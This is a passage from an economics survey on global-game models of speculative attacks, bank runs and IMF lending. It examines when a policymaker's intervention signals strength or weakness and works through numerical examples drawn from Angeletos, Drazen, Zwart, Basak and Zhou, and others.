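The existence of a single critical level also depends on the errors being uniform. Angeletos and colleagues give threshold formulas that hold for other error distributions, and the figures below apply them to normally distributed errors. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the errors, and keep r0 at 0.5. If agents stop at r1 = 0.7, strong policymakers lose from having the option when σ is above 0.36, but a slightly higher r1 helps them when σ is above 0.28. Between these two values, they do better than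 in the benchmark and would do better still if r1 were slightly higher.

Both values also change with r1. If agents stop at 0.9, they are about 0.39. If agents stop at 0.55, inaction brings a larger attack than in the benchmark whenever σ is above 0.27. With normal errors, there is always some r1 close enough to r0 for strong policymakers to lose from the option, even when σ is small, because almost all of them would be expected to intervene when doing so is nearly free. But they can always intervene, so they never lose more than the cost of the measure, which is tiny in these cases.

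A more serious concern is the assumption that agents have no information about θ except their own signals and the policy. Angeletos and Pavan make the same assumption for convenience, and say their results carry over to other prior beliefs if σ is small enough. But the harm to strong policymakers appears when σ is large, so this claim doesn't cover it. An agent whose signal could be off by 1 would rely heavily on anything else she knew. If she had good reason to think θ was above 1 before receiving her signal, she would be less likely to mistake inaction for weakness.

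### Does a strong intervention look like fear?

Lukyanov explains his result partly by a "signal of fear", in which a very forceful measure encourages a larger attack. At the start of their 2006 paper, Angeletos and colleagues raise a similar concern that a costly defence may reveal that a central bank is anxious to avoid an attack that would otherwise succeed.

Nobody attacks after an intervention in these equilibria, so fear of this kind plays no part in the proposition. At σ = 1, the policymaker with θ = 0.6 gets 0.40 if agents stop attacking at 0.7 and 0.20 if they stop at 0.9. The difference is the extra cost of the measure. A higher r1 therefore hurts her by raising the cost of the same protection, not by making agents more aggressive towards her.

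His explanation of why strong policymakers gain has a similar problem. In the proposition, the policymakers who gain from a higher r1 are those who don't intervene. Agents attack them less because, when fewer strong policymakers intervene, inaction is weaker evidence that a regime is about to fall. He instead suggests that, when signals are noisy, a strong policy move can reassure agents about a strong regime and so reduce attacks.

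The model does include something like a signal of fear, but it affects the policymakers who don't intervene. A strong government that puts no extra police on the streets might worry that people will conclude that it can't afford to. In the equilibria Lukyanov studies, a government that deploys extra police doesn't have this worry.

A separate difficulty is that he lets r1 go as high as r0 + √(2(1 − r0)), where his quadratic cost of intervening equals θ0. This limit is above 1 for every r0 below 1; with r0 = 0.5, it is 1.5. An agent who attacks at a cost above 1 loses money even if the regime falls, so she stays out whatever she believes about θ or the other agents.

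Agents therefore can't keep attacking until the policymaker raises the attack cost above 1. Suppose they were expected to stop only at 1.2. Reaching that level would cost the policymaker 0.245 under Lukyanov's cost function, but she could raise the attack cost to 1.01 for 0.13 and be certain that nobody would attack. The same move would break the inactive-policy equilibrium. If policymakers could choose levels above 1, every regime worth more than 0.125 would survive, because reaching 1 costs 0.125.

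Angeletos and colleagues avoid this by confining the policy to a range below 1. They add that if even the highest level in that range costs less than θ0, r1 cannot exceed the top of the range. Under the same restriction, Lukyanov's proposition holds for every remaining r1, since the sign of the bracket in the formula for xN doesn't depend on the measure's cost. But θL could then be at most 0.125, a quarter of θ0, so even the highest r1 would move the cutoff only a quarter of the way back to the benchmark. In the running example, reaching 1 costs exactly θ0, so r1 can move the outcome almost all the way back without exceeding 1.

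## When intervening makes the defender look weak

In the equilibria so far, a policymaker can invite a larger attack only by doing nothing. A policymaker who foresees that her regime will fall even if she intervenes does not intervene, because the measure would only add to her losses. Agents who see the measure therefore know that an attack would fail. An intervention can provoke an attack only if some policymakers intervene and lose the regime anyway. The model's assumptions about what the policymaker knows, what she wants, who decides to intervene and what agents are unsure of rule this out.

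### When the policymaker can't foresee the attack

Suppose agents are equally likely to be calm or hostile, and they know their mood but the policymaker doesn't. If she raises the cost of attacking from 0.5 to 0.6, no calm agents attack. Hostile agents all attack, because each takes the rise as a cue that the others will. Smaller rises have no effect, and larger ones work no better.

In the running example with σ = 0.1, there is then an equilibrium in which agents of either mood attack if they see no intervention and have signals below 0.25. The policymaker can expect:

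| Strength θ | Attack if she does nothing | Payoff if she does nothing | Expected payoff if she intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75% | 0 (falls) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0 (falls) | 0.025 |
| 0.28 | 35% | 0 (falls) | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.32 | 15% | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Policymakers with θ between 0.2 and 0.3 gamble by intervening. At θ = 0.28, intervening turns an attack by 35% of agents into either no attack or an attack by everyone. Policymakers with θ just below 0.3 would have kept their regimes by doing nothing, but half of those who intervene lose them.

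So provocation can happen in equilibrium, but hostile agents attack because of what they expect of each other, not because they think the regime is weaker than calm agents do. Both groups know that θ is between 0.2 and 0.3. The policymaker must also be uncertain about how agents will react to the measure, since the small risk of accidental collapse described earlier doesn't give agents a reason to attack.

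### When the weakest regimes are the ones that intervene

An intervention need not invite an attack, even if agents know that only very weak regimes intervene. In a variant by Angeletos and colleagues, the policymaker values every regime equally and doesn't mind an attack that fails. The weakest regimes that can be saved are then the ones that intervene, yet no attack follows.

Suppose again that the regime is always worth 0.5 to the defender and that agents stop attacking when the cost reaches 0.7. The defender then intervenes whenever the regime would survive if no one attacked but would fall if she did nothing. With σ = 0.1, she intervenes for every θ from 0 to 0.143, and agents who see no intervention attack if their signals are below 0.071. An agent with exactly that signal thinks θ is between −0.029 and 0.171. If the agent sees no intervention, she rules out values from 0 to 0.143.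 This leaves 0.029 on each side, so the agent puts the chance of a collapse at one half.

An agent who sees the measure knows that 15% of agents could bring the regime down. She still stays out, because she knows that θ isn't negative and expects nobody else to attack. A regime with θ = 0.1, which every agent would attack in the no-signalling benchmark, faces no attack after the intervention. The collapse threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.

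Angeletos and colleagues prove that equilibria of this kind exist for a wide class of payoffs, always with a collapse threshold below the benchmark. Their general version allows the cost of the measure to depend on θ, and allows the measure to strengthen the regime directly, as when a central bank borrows reserves (foreign currency it can use to buy its own). If the measure costs less for stronger regimes, policymakers may intervene in several separate ranges of θ. But intervening and then losing the regime is still worse for a policymaker than doing nothing, so if she can foresee the attack, agents can still infer from the measure that the regime will survive.

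### A high interest rate as a sign of resolve

Central banks sometimes come under more pressure after raising interest rates. The cost of borrowing alone can't explain this, and it can't easily explain the successes either. Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, points out that if traders expect a currency to lose just 0.5% overnight, only an annual interest rate above 500% makes it unprofitable to bet against it. Yet some moderate increases seem to calm markets, and even enormous ones don't always work. Hong Kong kept its peg in October 1997 after raising overnight rates to several hundred percent, while a similar increase in Sweden in September 1992 worked only briefly.

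Drazen's explanation is that speculators learn about the government from the interest rate. In his first model, they don't know the government's commitment, x, which is how much it would mind giving up the peg. In each period, a shock to the economy determines how high the interest rate must go to stop speculation and how much damage that does. The government defends if x is at least the damage minus the value of being able to decide again next period.

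For example, suppose speculators think x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and ignore the value of waiting. If defending the peg costs 0.4, governments with x below 0.4 give up, so speculators put the chance of a devaluation at 40%. After seeing a defence, they know x is at least 0.4. If the same circumstances return, they expect no devaluation. If worse circumstances raise the cost of defending to 0.7, they put the chance of a devaluation at 50%, instead of the 70% they would have estimated at the start.

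A brief rise in interest rates can have a lasting effect, one larger than its cost to speculators would suggest. A government strongly committed to the peg (a high x) may want to defend it in hard times because less committed governments would not. Drazen adds that this makes sense only if the hard times are temporary. If they last, the government wastes resources on a reputation it can't use, which he thinks happened to the United Kingdom in the early 1990s.

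In this model a defence is never bad news, because governments differ only in commitment and have only one way to defend the peg.

### A high interest rate as a sign of low reserves

In Drazen's second model, speculators don't know the central bank's reserves either, and the government can also defend the peg by borrowing reserves and selling them to speculators. If the peg holds, the speculators' money flows back and the central bank can repay the loan cheaply. If the peg breaks, the central bank has to repay in foreign currency that has become more expensive. Raising the interest rate costs the same whether or not the peg holds. After the government chooses its defense, bad luck may still force it to devalue, especially when reserves are low.

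In an invented example, a rate rise costs the government 0.3, while borrowing costs 0.1 if the peg holds and 0.8 if it breaks. With high reserves, the chance that bad luck breaks the peg is 10%, so borrowing costs 0.17 on average and the government borrows. With low reserves, the chance is 50% and borrowing costs 0.45 on average, so the government raises the interest rate. Speculators can therefore infer from a rate rise that reserves are low. Commitment plays no part in the government's choice, because it loses x if the peg breaks, whichever defence it has used.

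Commitment determines whether the government defends at all. If it gives up, it loses x for certain. If it raises the rate with low reserves, it loses 0.3 and still has a 50% chance of losing x, so it defends only if x is at least 0.6. A government with high reserves defends if x is at least 0.19. A rate rise therefore shows that the government is committed and that its reserves are low.

Whether this is good or bad news overall depends on what speculators were unsure of. The table shows the chance they give to a devaluation before any defence, and the chance they give to one in the next period after they have seen a rate rise and the peg has held. If they don't know x, they think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and if they don't know the reserves, they think high and low are equally likely.

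| What speculators don't know | Before any defence | After a rate rise |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (they know reserves are low) | 80% | 50% |
| Commitment and reserves | 53.5% | 50% |
| Reserves (they know x is 1) | 30% | 50% |

In the last row, speculators had no doubt that the government would defend the peg, so they learn only that its reserves are low. The same action by the same government that reassures them in the first row now alarms them, which Drazen calls "perverse feedback". A borrowing defence would have lowered their estimate to 10% in both cases where they don't know the reserves.

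These numbers are based on the assumption that governments ignore how their choice affects later speculation. If they considered this, a government with low reserves might be tempted to borrow reserves to look stronger. Drazen reports that in a two-period version, governments with low reserves still raise rates despite the bad signal, because running down or borrowing reserves is too dangerous for them.

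In this model, unlike the game with a single observed measure, the peg can break after the government has defended it, and the governments most at risk of this are the ones that raise interest rates. A rate rise makes the government look weak only if both are true. If bad luck were equally likely at any level of reserves, a rate rise would reveal nothing about that risk.

Drazen argues that a rate rise is instead a sign of financial health if speculators are unsure about the government's finances and not about its reserves. Higher rates add to the cost of government debt, so a government with large debts is reluctant to raise them.

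Higher interest rates can also hurt a peg without signaling anything about the defender. In a comment printed with Drazen's primer, Robert Flood of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes a model he developed with Olivier Jeanne, in which a rate rise before an attack always brings the attack forward. The extra interest adds to government debt, which lowers the value the currency would have without the peg, so speculators attack sooner.

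### When a lender decides to intervene

In the basic game, the policymaker decides whether to intervene. When a country runs short of foreign currency, however, the IMF, which lends to governments in difficulty, may decide instead. Zwart (2007), in *The mixed blessing of IMF intervention*, studies a run on a country by its creditors. The IMF's loan gives the country money to pay the creditors who leave, but creditors also learn from the loan that the IMF thought help was necessary.

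Adding a lender to the running example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. The agents are now creditors, attacking means withdrawing their money, and θ is the share of withdrawals the country can withstand. The cost of attacking stays at 0.5. The lender knows θ and lends to every country with θ below 0.55, including those the loan won't save. A loan of size m raises the share of withdrawals the country can withstand by m.

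Without the lender, 40% of creditors withdraw from a country with θ = 0.52, and it survives. Now suppose it gets a loan of 0.02. If the loan revealed nothing about θ, creditors with signals below 0.48 would withdraw, and a creditor with a signal of exactly 0.48 would put the chance of a collapse at 50%. But she learns from the loan that θ is below 0.55, which rules out the highest values she thought possible and raises her estimate to 59%. She withdraws, which gives creditors with slightly higher signals even more reason to withdraw, and this continues until everyone has withdrawn. The country falls even though it can now withstand withdrawals by 54% of its creditors.

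The outcome for the countries that receive loans depends on the size of the loan:

| Size of loan, m | Which recipients fall (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All of them |
| 0.05 to 0.45 | Only those below 0.5 − m at best, and all of them at worst |
| Above 0.45 | Only those below 0.5 − m |

A loan above 0.45 lets the strongest recipients survive a run by every creditor, so creditors with high signals stay whatever they expect the others to do. In the middle range, the bad news and the extra money both matter, and creditors' expectations of each other decide the outcome. For example, with a loan of 0.2, a country with θ = 0.35 may see only a quarter of its creditors withdraw, which it can easily withstand.

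The effect of a small loan also depends on how precise creditors' signals are. If σ is 0.01, a creditor with a signal of 0.48 already knows that θ is below 0.55 and learns nothing from the loan. The loan then no longer makes a full run inevitable, although creditors may still run if each expects the others to.

Countries above 0.55 benefit from this lender, because creditors who see no loan conclude that the country doesn't need one, and nobody withdraws.

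The lender in this example follows a fixed rule, whereas Zwart's IMF chooses strategically when to lend. If the IMF has large resources, it uses the signal to aim for a "half run", in which only some creditors leave and its money makes up for the harm they do. If its resources are small, the money may not make up for the bad news, and Zwart concludes that the IMF's presence can be distorting.

### When the lender's decision is good news

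Brandes and Schüle (2007), in *IMF's Assistance*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, the IMF has already lent to the country and has to decide whether to renew its loan, possibly with extra money, m. The IMF holds a share t of the country's debt, and private creditors hold the rest. Each creditor has a private signal about the country's liquid resources, θ, and the IMF has its own signal. Creditors see what the IMF does before deciding whether to renew their loans. The country defaults if the share of loans withdrawn exceeds θ + m.

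The IMF stays only if its signal is good enough. Its payoff doesn't depend on saving an insolvent country (one with θ below 0). If it expects a rescue to be too expensive, it would rather keep its money for other countries.

Brandes and Schüle solve the model for an IMF that knows much less than private creditors and for one that knows much more. Suppose that the IMF holds 20% of the debt and can add another 10%, and that a creditor who leaves earns half of what a renewed loan would pay. The country then defaults if θ is below:

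| The IMF's information | If the IMF stays | If the IMF leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Much less precise than creditors' | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Much more precise than creditors' | −0.1 | 1 |

In the first row, creditors ignore the IMF's decision and rely on their own signals, so the thresholds differ by 0.3, the amount of money the IMF controls. In the second row, creditors copy the IMF whatever their own signals. If it stays, every solvent country survives, even without the extra 10%. If it leaves, even a country with θ = 0.9 defaults, though an IMF this well informed has little reason to abandon such a country.

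A well-informed lender therefore reassures creditors in this model, while Zwart's can alarm them. The difference comes from which countries each lender doesn't support. Brandes and Schüle's IMF drops hopeless countries, so by staying it shows that the country isn't hopeless. The lender in the example above turns away only countries that don't need its help, so its loans show that the country isn't strong. If it also refused countries below 0.1, creditors who saw even a loan of 0.02 would know that the country could survive if nobody withdrew, and an equilibrium in which everyone stays would become possible.

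Some lenders are unable to refuse a loan. *Mixed Signals* (2015) argues that political interests can make lenders willing to lend and also make the borrower's promises of reform less credible. Accepting a loan also reveals bad news about the borrower's economy, so the net effect on what private lenders charge depends on whether the money outweighs that news. The effect of the news is hard to separate from the effect of the crisis that led to the loan. *Stigma or Cushion?* found that the apparent harm to a country's creditworthiness disappeared after accounting for which countries enter IMF programmes.

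### Defending a peg in order to look strong

A government may also care what people believe for reasons other than the next attack. In *Speculative Attacks and Risk Management*, Pathak and Tirole (2006) study a government that knows whether its country's fundamentals are strong or weak and wants others to think they are strong, because voters are then more likely to re-elect it or foreign investors more likely to lend to its firms. This assumption seems reasonable. They cite research by Cooper, later updated by Frankel, in which nearly 30% of governments fell within a year of a devaluation, compared with 14% in a control group.

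In the model, speculators first demand dollars for their pesos at the pegged rate. The government then either pays or lets the currency float, and the market revises its beliefs. If a government with weak fundamentals would give up the peg, defending it makes a government look strong. The weak government then has a reason to defend the peg too, even though it loses money by doing so. Suppose the peg is 10 pesos to the dollar and the currency will later fall to 20. Speculators who hand over 1,000 pesos receive 100 dollars for money that will soon be worth 50, so the country loses 50 dollars.

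Such losses make the country poorer and the currency even weaker, which gives other speculators more reason to join in. If the peg undervalues the currency, the country gains from an attack instead. If the rate later moves to 8 pesos to the dollar, for example, speculators will have received 100 dollars for pesos that are then worth 125. The country's gain strengthens the currency and gives other speculators less reason to attack. In the regime-change game used so far, by contrast, a larger attack always gives others more reason to join.

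In Pathak and Tirole's model, the government defends the peg after the attack has started, but it can also take precautions beforehand, such as encouraging firms to insure themselves against a devaluation or to borrow for longer periods. These precautions would reveal that it expects the currency to fall, which would undo the effect of defending the peg. The government therefore discourages insurance, which leaves firms more exposed if a devaluation comes. Pathak and Tirole note that before its crisis, Mexico replaced much of its peso debt with debt linked to the dollar, so that a devaluation would increase what it owed. This signaled to investors that the government didn't intend to let the peso fall.

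Insuring firms preemptively would thus make the government look weak. The government foresees this and doesn't offer the insurance, so nobody observes the reaction.

### When provocation follows from the model

Angeletos and colleagues warn that a costly defence may backfire, and Lukyanov suggests that a heavy police presence may look like fear, but these are only verbal interpretations of their models. In the equilibria they construct, an intervention can bring a larger attack only if it is unexpected, and no policymaker in those equilibria makes an unexpected intervention.

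In the police example, intervening would make the government look weak only if its motives or information were different. Ministers might send in the police even when they expect to lose, because they want to be seen to have tried or because a few more days in power are worth it to them. Protesters could then no longer infer that the government will survive. To read the police as a sign of weakness, they would also have to think that desperate governments are more likely than secure ones to send them, and to have been unsure beforehand which kind they were facing. Drazen's second model meets these conditions because low reserves are hidden, make a collapse more likely and lead the government to choose the rate rise. The lender that helps every country below 0.55 also meets them, as long as creditors' signals are imprecise and its loans are small.

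An intervention can also increase the risk of a run without making the defender look weak. Schilling's *Smooth Regulatory Intervention* (2024) compares policies against runs on financial firms and finds that common ones, including emergency liquidity assistance and withdrawal fees, can make a firm less stable or have effects that cancel out. For example, an investor who expects a withdrawal fee has a reason to withdraw before it applies, even if she learns nothing about the firm from the fee.

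## Defending without sending the signal

An intervention reveals information about the regime because the policymaker knows θ when she chooses it. She can avoid revealing this information by choosing before she learns θ.

### Fixing the cost in advance

Suppose the policymaker in the running example sets the cost of attacking at 0.7 before she learns θ and can't change it later. Her choice reveals nothing about θ, just like a law that raises the cost for every regime. The game has one equilibrium, with a threshold of 0.3, compared with 0.5 in the no-signalling benchmark. The higher cost lowers her payoff by 0.2 at every strength, even where nobody would have attacked. In the active-policy equilibrium at r1 = 0.7, the threshold is 0.2, and only policymakers with θ between 0.2 and 0.32 take this loss.

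With σ = 0.1, her payoffs are:

| Strength θ | Cost fixed at 0.5 | Cost fixed at 0.7 | Free to choose, agents stop at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 (falls) | −0.20 (falls) | 0 (falls) |
| 0.25 | 0 (falls) | −0.20 (falls) | 0.05 (pays) |
| 0.40 | 0 (falls) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every policymaker gets a payoff at least 0.2 lower with the cost fixed at 0.7 than in the active-policy equilibrium. But she can't choose which equilibrium agents play. In the inactive-policy equilibrium her payoffs are those in the first column, and policymakers with θ between 0.33 and 0.56 would do better with the cost fixed at 0.7. A cost of 0.7 saves a regime with θ = 0.4 if the policymaker sets it in advance, but not if she surprises agents with it in the inactive-policy equilibrium, because they then take it as bad news about the regime.

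She has to decide where to fix the cost before she knows which row of the table applies to her. If she gives equal weight to every strength from 0 to 1, her average payoff is 0.35 with the cost fixed at 0.5, 0.25 with it fixed at 0.7, and 0.45 in the active-policy equilibrium. So if she had to commit, she would do nothing. Raising the cost in advance would be worthwhile only if it reduced her payoff by much less. Under Lukyanov's cost function, raising it to 0.7 would take only 0.02 from her, and fixing it there would give her 0.43 on average.

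Angeletos and Pavan point out that committing in advance appeals only to a policymaker who expects to be strong. This is true of a commitment to leave the cost at its baseline, but not of every commitment. With the cost fixed at 0.7, the policymaker with θ = 0.4 gets a payoff of 0.20, compared with zero in the inactive-policy equilibrium.

The commitment must also bind her after she learns θ. If she learns that θ is 0.9 and can still cancel the measure and recover the 0.2, she will. Keeping the measure would then be a choice she made knowing θ, and agents would draw conclusions from it.

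### Choosing not to know

Lukyanov suggests that a policymaker can sometimes protect herself by remaining uninformed, since she can't reveal what she doesn't know. He makes this claim while discussing related work and again in his conclusion, but his paper doesn't prove it; in his model, the policymaker always observes θ before she sets the policy.

The claim can still be checked, because a policy set by an uninformed policymaker reveals nothing about θ, just like one fixed in advance. She doesn't need to know θ beforehand to decide at the last stage whether to hold on, because she can infer enough about it from the size of the attack. With σ = 0.1 and the cost at 0.5, an attack by 25% of agents means that θ is 0.55, so she holds on. If everyone attacks, θ is at most 0.4 and she gives up, and if nobody does, θ is at least 0.6.

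Ignorance therefore helps the policymaker only when the option to intervene does more harm than good on average. At σ = 0.1, it leaves her about 0.1 worse off (0.35 instead of 0.45) if agents would otherwise have played the active-policy equilibrium at 0.7. In the earlier example with σ = 1, where she gives equal weight to every strength from 0 to 2 and agents hold out for 0.9, it leaves her about 0.01 better off. Agents must also believe that she is uninformed. A central bank knows its own reserves, so traders are unlikely to believe that it does not know how long it could defend a peg.

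A policymaker can decide what she knows herself, but not what agents know. Kyriazis and Lou (2023) study a game in which a leader moves first and agents then coordinate, in a paper subtitled *How informed followers can undermine efficient leadership*. Lukyanov reports their finding that noise can leave either one rationalizable outcome or several, meaning outcomes that survive the kind of round-by-round elimination used for the benchmark. If the followers' information causes the trouble, keeping the leader ignorant may not help.

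### Testing the regime in public

If the policymaker published θ, it would become common knowledge, and any regime with θ between 0 and 1 could survive or fall depending on what agents expected. Announcing only that θ is above 0 would make it possible for all agents to stay out, but they could still all attack.

In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) look for announcements that work even if agents respond in the worst rationalizable way. Before θ is determined, the policymaker commits to a public rule for what she will disclose at each level of θ. Agents also have private signals. Inostroza and Pavan prove that she loses nothing by using a rule that always leads all agents to take the same action. If a higher private signal always makes stronger regimes relatively more likely, as it does in the running example, a pass-or-fail announcement is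 enough.

In the running example with σ = 0.1, suppose the policymaker passes every regime above 0.41 and fails the rest. An agent with a signal of 0.5, who is indifferent in the benchmark, knows that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A pass rules out the range from 0.4 to 0.41, which lowers her estimate of the chance of collapse to 0.09/0.19, or 47%. She stays out, which makes an attack less promising for agents with slightly lower signals, and so on until nobody attacks. This works for any pass mark above 0.4 but not for lower ones.

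The test saves regimes with θ between 0.4 and 0.5 at no cost, but it saves far fewer if signals are precise. When σ is 0.01, an agent with a signal of 0.5 knows that θ is at least 0.49, so a pass gives her new information only if the pass mark is above 0.49.

The policymaker can do better by passing some weaker regimes and failing some stronger ones. With σ = 0.1, she could pass regimes between 0.335 and 0.375 and those above 0.401. The agent with a signal of 0.5 knows that θ is at least 0.4, so the extra passes don't affect her. An agent with a signal of 0.35 who learns that the regime passed knows that θ is between 0.335 and 0.375 or between 0.401 and 0.45. Even if she expects every regime in the lower range to fall, she puts the chance of collapse at 0.04/0.089, or 45%, and doesn't attack. A regime with θ = 0.35 then survives, while one with θ = 0.39 falls.

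Such a rule would be hard to defend in public. Inostroza and Pavan show that a single pass mark is best if the policymaker cares sufficiently more about saving strong regimes than weak ones, and if the agents who matter most can't rule out from their private signals that the regime is beyond saving. The second condition fails here, since the agent with a signal of 0.5 knows that θ isn't negative.

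The test works because it leaves agents uncertain about θ. An agent who stays out can't tell whether others stay out because they know the regime is safe or because they count on each other. But in one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, there are only two possible signals, and which one is better news depends on the range θ is in. In that example, no pass/fail test can protect every regime with θ above 0, but a test that also discloses whether θ is close to 1 can.

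All of this depends on the policymaker keeping to her rule. If θ is 0.3, she would like to announce a pass, but if agents thought she could do so, they would learn nothing from a pass. She therefore has to commit to telling the truth, even when it brings down her regime, but not to any costly measure.

### An alert worth waiting for

If agents can choose when to attack, the policymaker can protect more regimes, and with a weaker promise. In *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025), the policymaker promises to sound an alert at a set date if the regime is by then bound to fall whatever the remaining agents do. It may be bound to fall because it is weak or because too many agents have already attacked.

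Basak and Zhou explain the idea with two players, who can each attack now or wait and decide later. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that the regime is weak and falls even if neither attacks, a 70% chance that it is of medium strength and falls if either attacks, and a 20% chance that it is strong and survives even if both attack. Attacking now earns 1 for certain. Never attacking earns 2 if the regime survives and 0 if it falls. Attacking later earns 1, or 0.9 if the regime would have fallen without that attack.

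Without an alert, a player who expects the other to attack now gets 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 on average by staying out and 1 by attacking, so both may attack. With an alert, two rounds of elimination rule this out:

1. Nobody waits and then ignores the alert. A player who is going to attack whether or not the alert sounds does better to attack now and avoid the risk of getting only 0.9. A player who hears the alert knows that the regime will fall, so she attacks. Anyone who waits therefore attacks if the alert sounds and stays out if it doesn't.
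2. Waiting is then better than attacking now, even if the other player attacks now. The alert sounds unless the regime is strong, so waiting earns 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12 on average. If the other player waits too, it earns 1.89.

Waiting for the alert and following it is therefore the only rationalizable choice, so medium and strong regimes always survive. This holds with these probabilities as long as the delay reduces payoffs by less than 0.25.

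Announcing at the start that the regime isn't weak would not have this effect, because players could still attack after hearing it. Since waiting lowers a player's payoff, she would wait for an alert only if she planned to act on it. When it doesn't sound, each player can be sure that the other, if she waited, will stay out. The alert must also depend on earlier attacks. If it sounded only for weak regimes, waiting would not protect a player who feared that the other had already attacked.

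Basak and Zhou extend the result to a large crowd with almost any pattern of private signals. Let g be the least an agent gains by staying out rather than attacking when the regime survives, and let ε be the lowest probability any agent assigns to the regime being safe, meaning that it survives whatever others do. The alert must come before an agent's loss from delaying an attack reaches gε/(1 − ε). In their example of government debt, an investor who pulls out early gets 1, which is worth less the longer they wait, while one who stays gets 2 if the government repays. If investors discount the future at 5% a year and each sees at least a 1% chance that the government is safe, the alert must come within about 74 days. If each sees at least a 10% chance, it can come more than two years later, provided the debt hasn't matured by then.

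Waiting is riskier in a bank run, because the bank may fail before the alert. Basak and Zhou suppose that the bank becomes vulnerable only when an expected shock arrives, so the risk of waiting depends on the chance, G, that the shock comes before the alert. They also consider normally distributed errors, which let some agents be almost certain that the bank isn't safe, so some panic remains. With the payoffs of the running example, and assuming that those who run too late do no better than those who never run, the bank falls if θ is below G/(1 + G). This threshold is 0.09 when G is 10% and 0.01 when G is 1%. If the shock is certain to come first, the threshold is 0.5 and the alert is useless.

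In theory, a quick alert protects nearly every regime above 0 at no cost, even when agents' signals are very precise and a pass/fail test would save almost none. It also requires little commitment. A policymaker who only wants the regime to survive has no reason to lie, since a false alert would destroy a regime that could survive and suppressing a true one would save nothing. But a minister who valued a few more days in power would be tempted to suppress the alert, because everyone attacks as soon as it sounds.

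The alert also requires that the policymaker can see how many agents have attacked so far and that agents are free to wait, unlike creditors whose loans come due on fixed dates. Attacks must also be irreversible. Otherwise agents could attack at once, planning to reverse their attacks if no alert came, and those early attacks might trigger the alert.

Basak and Zhou compare their alert to the stress test that US bank supervisors ran in 2009. The supervisors announced the procedure on 10 February and published the results on 7 May. Basak and Zhou cite several studies that concluded the test was effective. But supervisors often combine such tests with other policies, so the 2009 test's success is weak evidence that the announcement itself calmed depositors.

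### Propaganda

A policymaker who can't commit to telling the truth might try to mislead agents instead. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025), the regime can spend resources to shift every citizen's private signal upwards, and an opposition leader can spend resources to shift it downwards. Both know θ. Some citizens are partisans who attack whatever their signals, and neither side knows how many there are when choosing how much to spend.

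Citizens in this model naively treat their signals as unbiased and don't consider why someone would want to influence them, so propaganda reveals nothing to them about the regime. Rational citizens would try to correct for the bias and would also learn from the absence of propaganda, just as agents in the active-policy equilibrium learn from inaction.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova state that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda while the opposition does not. Their formulas support this only for regimes that are certain to fall however few partisans there are. At the threshold they calculate, where the regime might still survive, the two sides exert equal effort. For example, if attacking costs 0.5, the standard deviation of signal errors is 1 and the opposition's gain from a collapse equals the parameter that scales its costs, each side shifts signals by about 0.19 and the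 shifts cancel out.

They also find that neither side spends anything when θ is above 1, because the regime is sure to survive. But the regime's payoff in their model is θ minus the size of the attack, as in the running example, so a regime with θ just above 1 would still gain by making the attack smaller.

### Reputation

A policymaker who faces repeated attacks may not need a formal commitment if agents come to expect a certain response from her. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (Luo, 2025) studies a government that faces a possible revolt in every period until one succeeds. The government can punish the participants in a failed revolt, but doing so makes it worse off. Since the revolt is already over, a government that cared only about the current period would never punish anyone. Citizens would know this and all attack, since they would have nothing to lose.

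Luo shows that a reputation for punishing rebels may fail to deter revolts when everyone knows the regime's strength. If citizens think the government may be of a type that always punishes, an ordinary government can punish rebels to be taken for that type. But unless the regime could withstand the whole population, it will fall if all citizens attack, and a fallen government can't punish them. Every payoff the government could get without a reputation therefore remains possible with one.

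Reputation works if citizens also have slightly different private signals about the regime's strength. No citizen can then be sure that a revolt will succeed, so the punishment for failure matters to them. Luo proves that if these differences are very small and the government is very patient, it gets the payoff it could have secured by committing to a punishment in advance. This holds in every equilibrium in which the government doesn't randomise. Private signals alone are not enough either, because if citizens know that the government is the ordinary type, there are again many equilibria, including one in which it never punishes and soon falls.

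In Luo's model, the regime's strength changes at random from one period to the next, so a past punishment shows how the government treats rebels but not how strong the regime is now. Huang (2017), in *Defending against speculative attacks*, examines a policymaker's reputation when strength stays the same and agents keep receiving signals about it. According to Luo, reputation then has such a strong effect that nobody attacks in the only equilibrium, and the policymaker never has to defend the regime. In Luo's model, by contrast, some citizens revolt and the government has to carry out costly punishments.

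A reputation is also worth less to a regime that may not last long enough to use it. A government with a 20% chance of falling in each period lasts five periods on average. Luo notes that this risk can make even a patient government unwilling to take harsh measures now in return for safety later. Among governments that can commit to a level of punishment, the more patient ones choose harsher levels because they value staying in power more.

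## Evidence from currency defences, IMF loans and emergency borrowing

It is hard to tell whether real interventions deter attacks or invite them, because economists can't observe θ, policymakers decide whether to intervene partly based on it, and agents may expect different things of each other in two similar crises.

### Why the theory is hard to test

In the running example with σ = 0.1, suppose 100 countries have strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, and agents stop attacking once the cost of doing so reaches 0.7. The 20 weakest countries fall without intervening, the next 12 intervene and survive, and the other 68 survive without intervening. An economist who can't observe θ would find that every country that intervened survived, compared with 77% of those that didn't, and might conclude that intervening raises the chance of survival by 23 percentage points. But if no country could intervene,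 50 would fall, so the option to intervene saves 30 countries. Eighteen of those 30 never intervene, so the economist counts them as having survived without help.

Another problem is that many studies include only countries that were attacked, so they leave out interventions that deterred an attack, such as the 12 successful ones in this example. Now suppose that agents are equally likely to be calm or hostile, as in the earlier example where a rise to 0.6 stops calm agents and provokes hostile ones. Ten of the 100 countries then gamble on intervening. Five face calm agents and escape attack, and five face hostile agents and fall. Among the countries attacked, all five that intervened fell, while 5 of the 25 that did nothing survived. In this sample, intervening seems to make things worse, although about nine of the ten countries that intervened would have fallen if they had done nothing.

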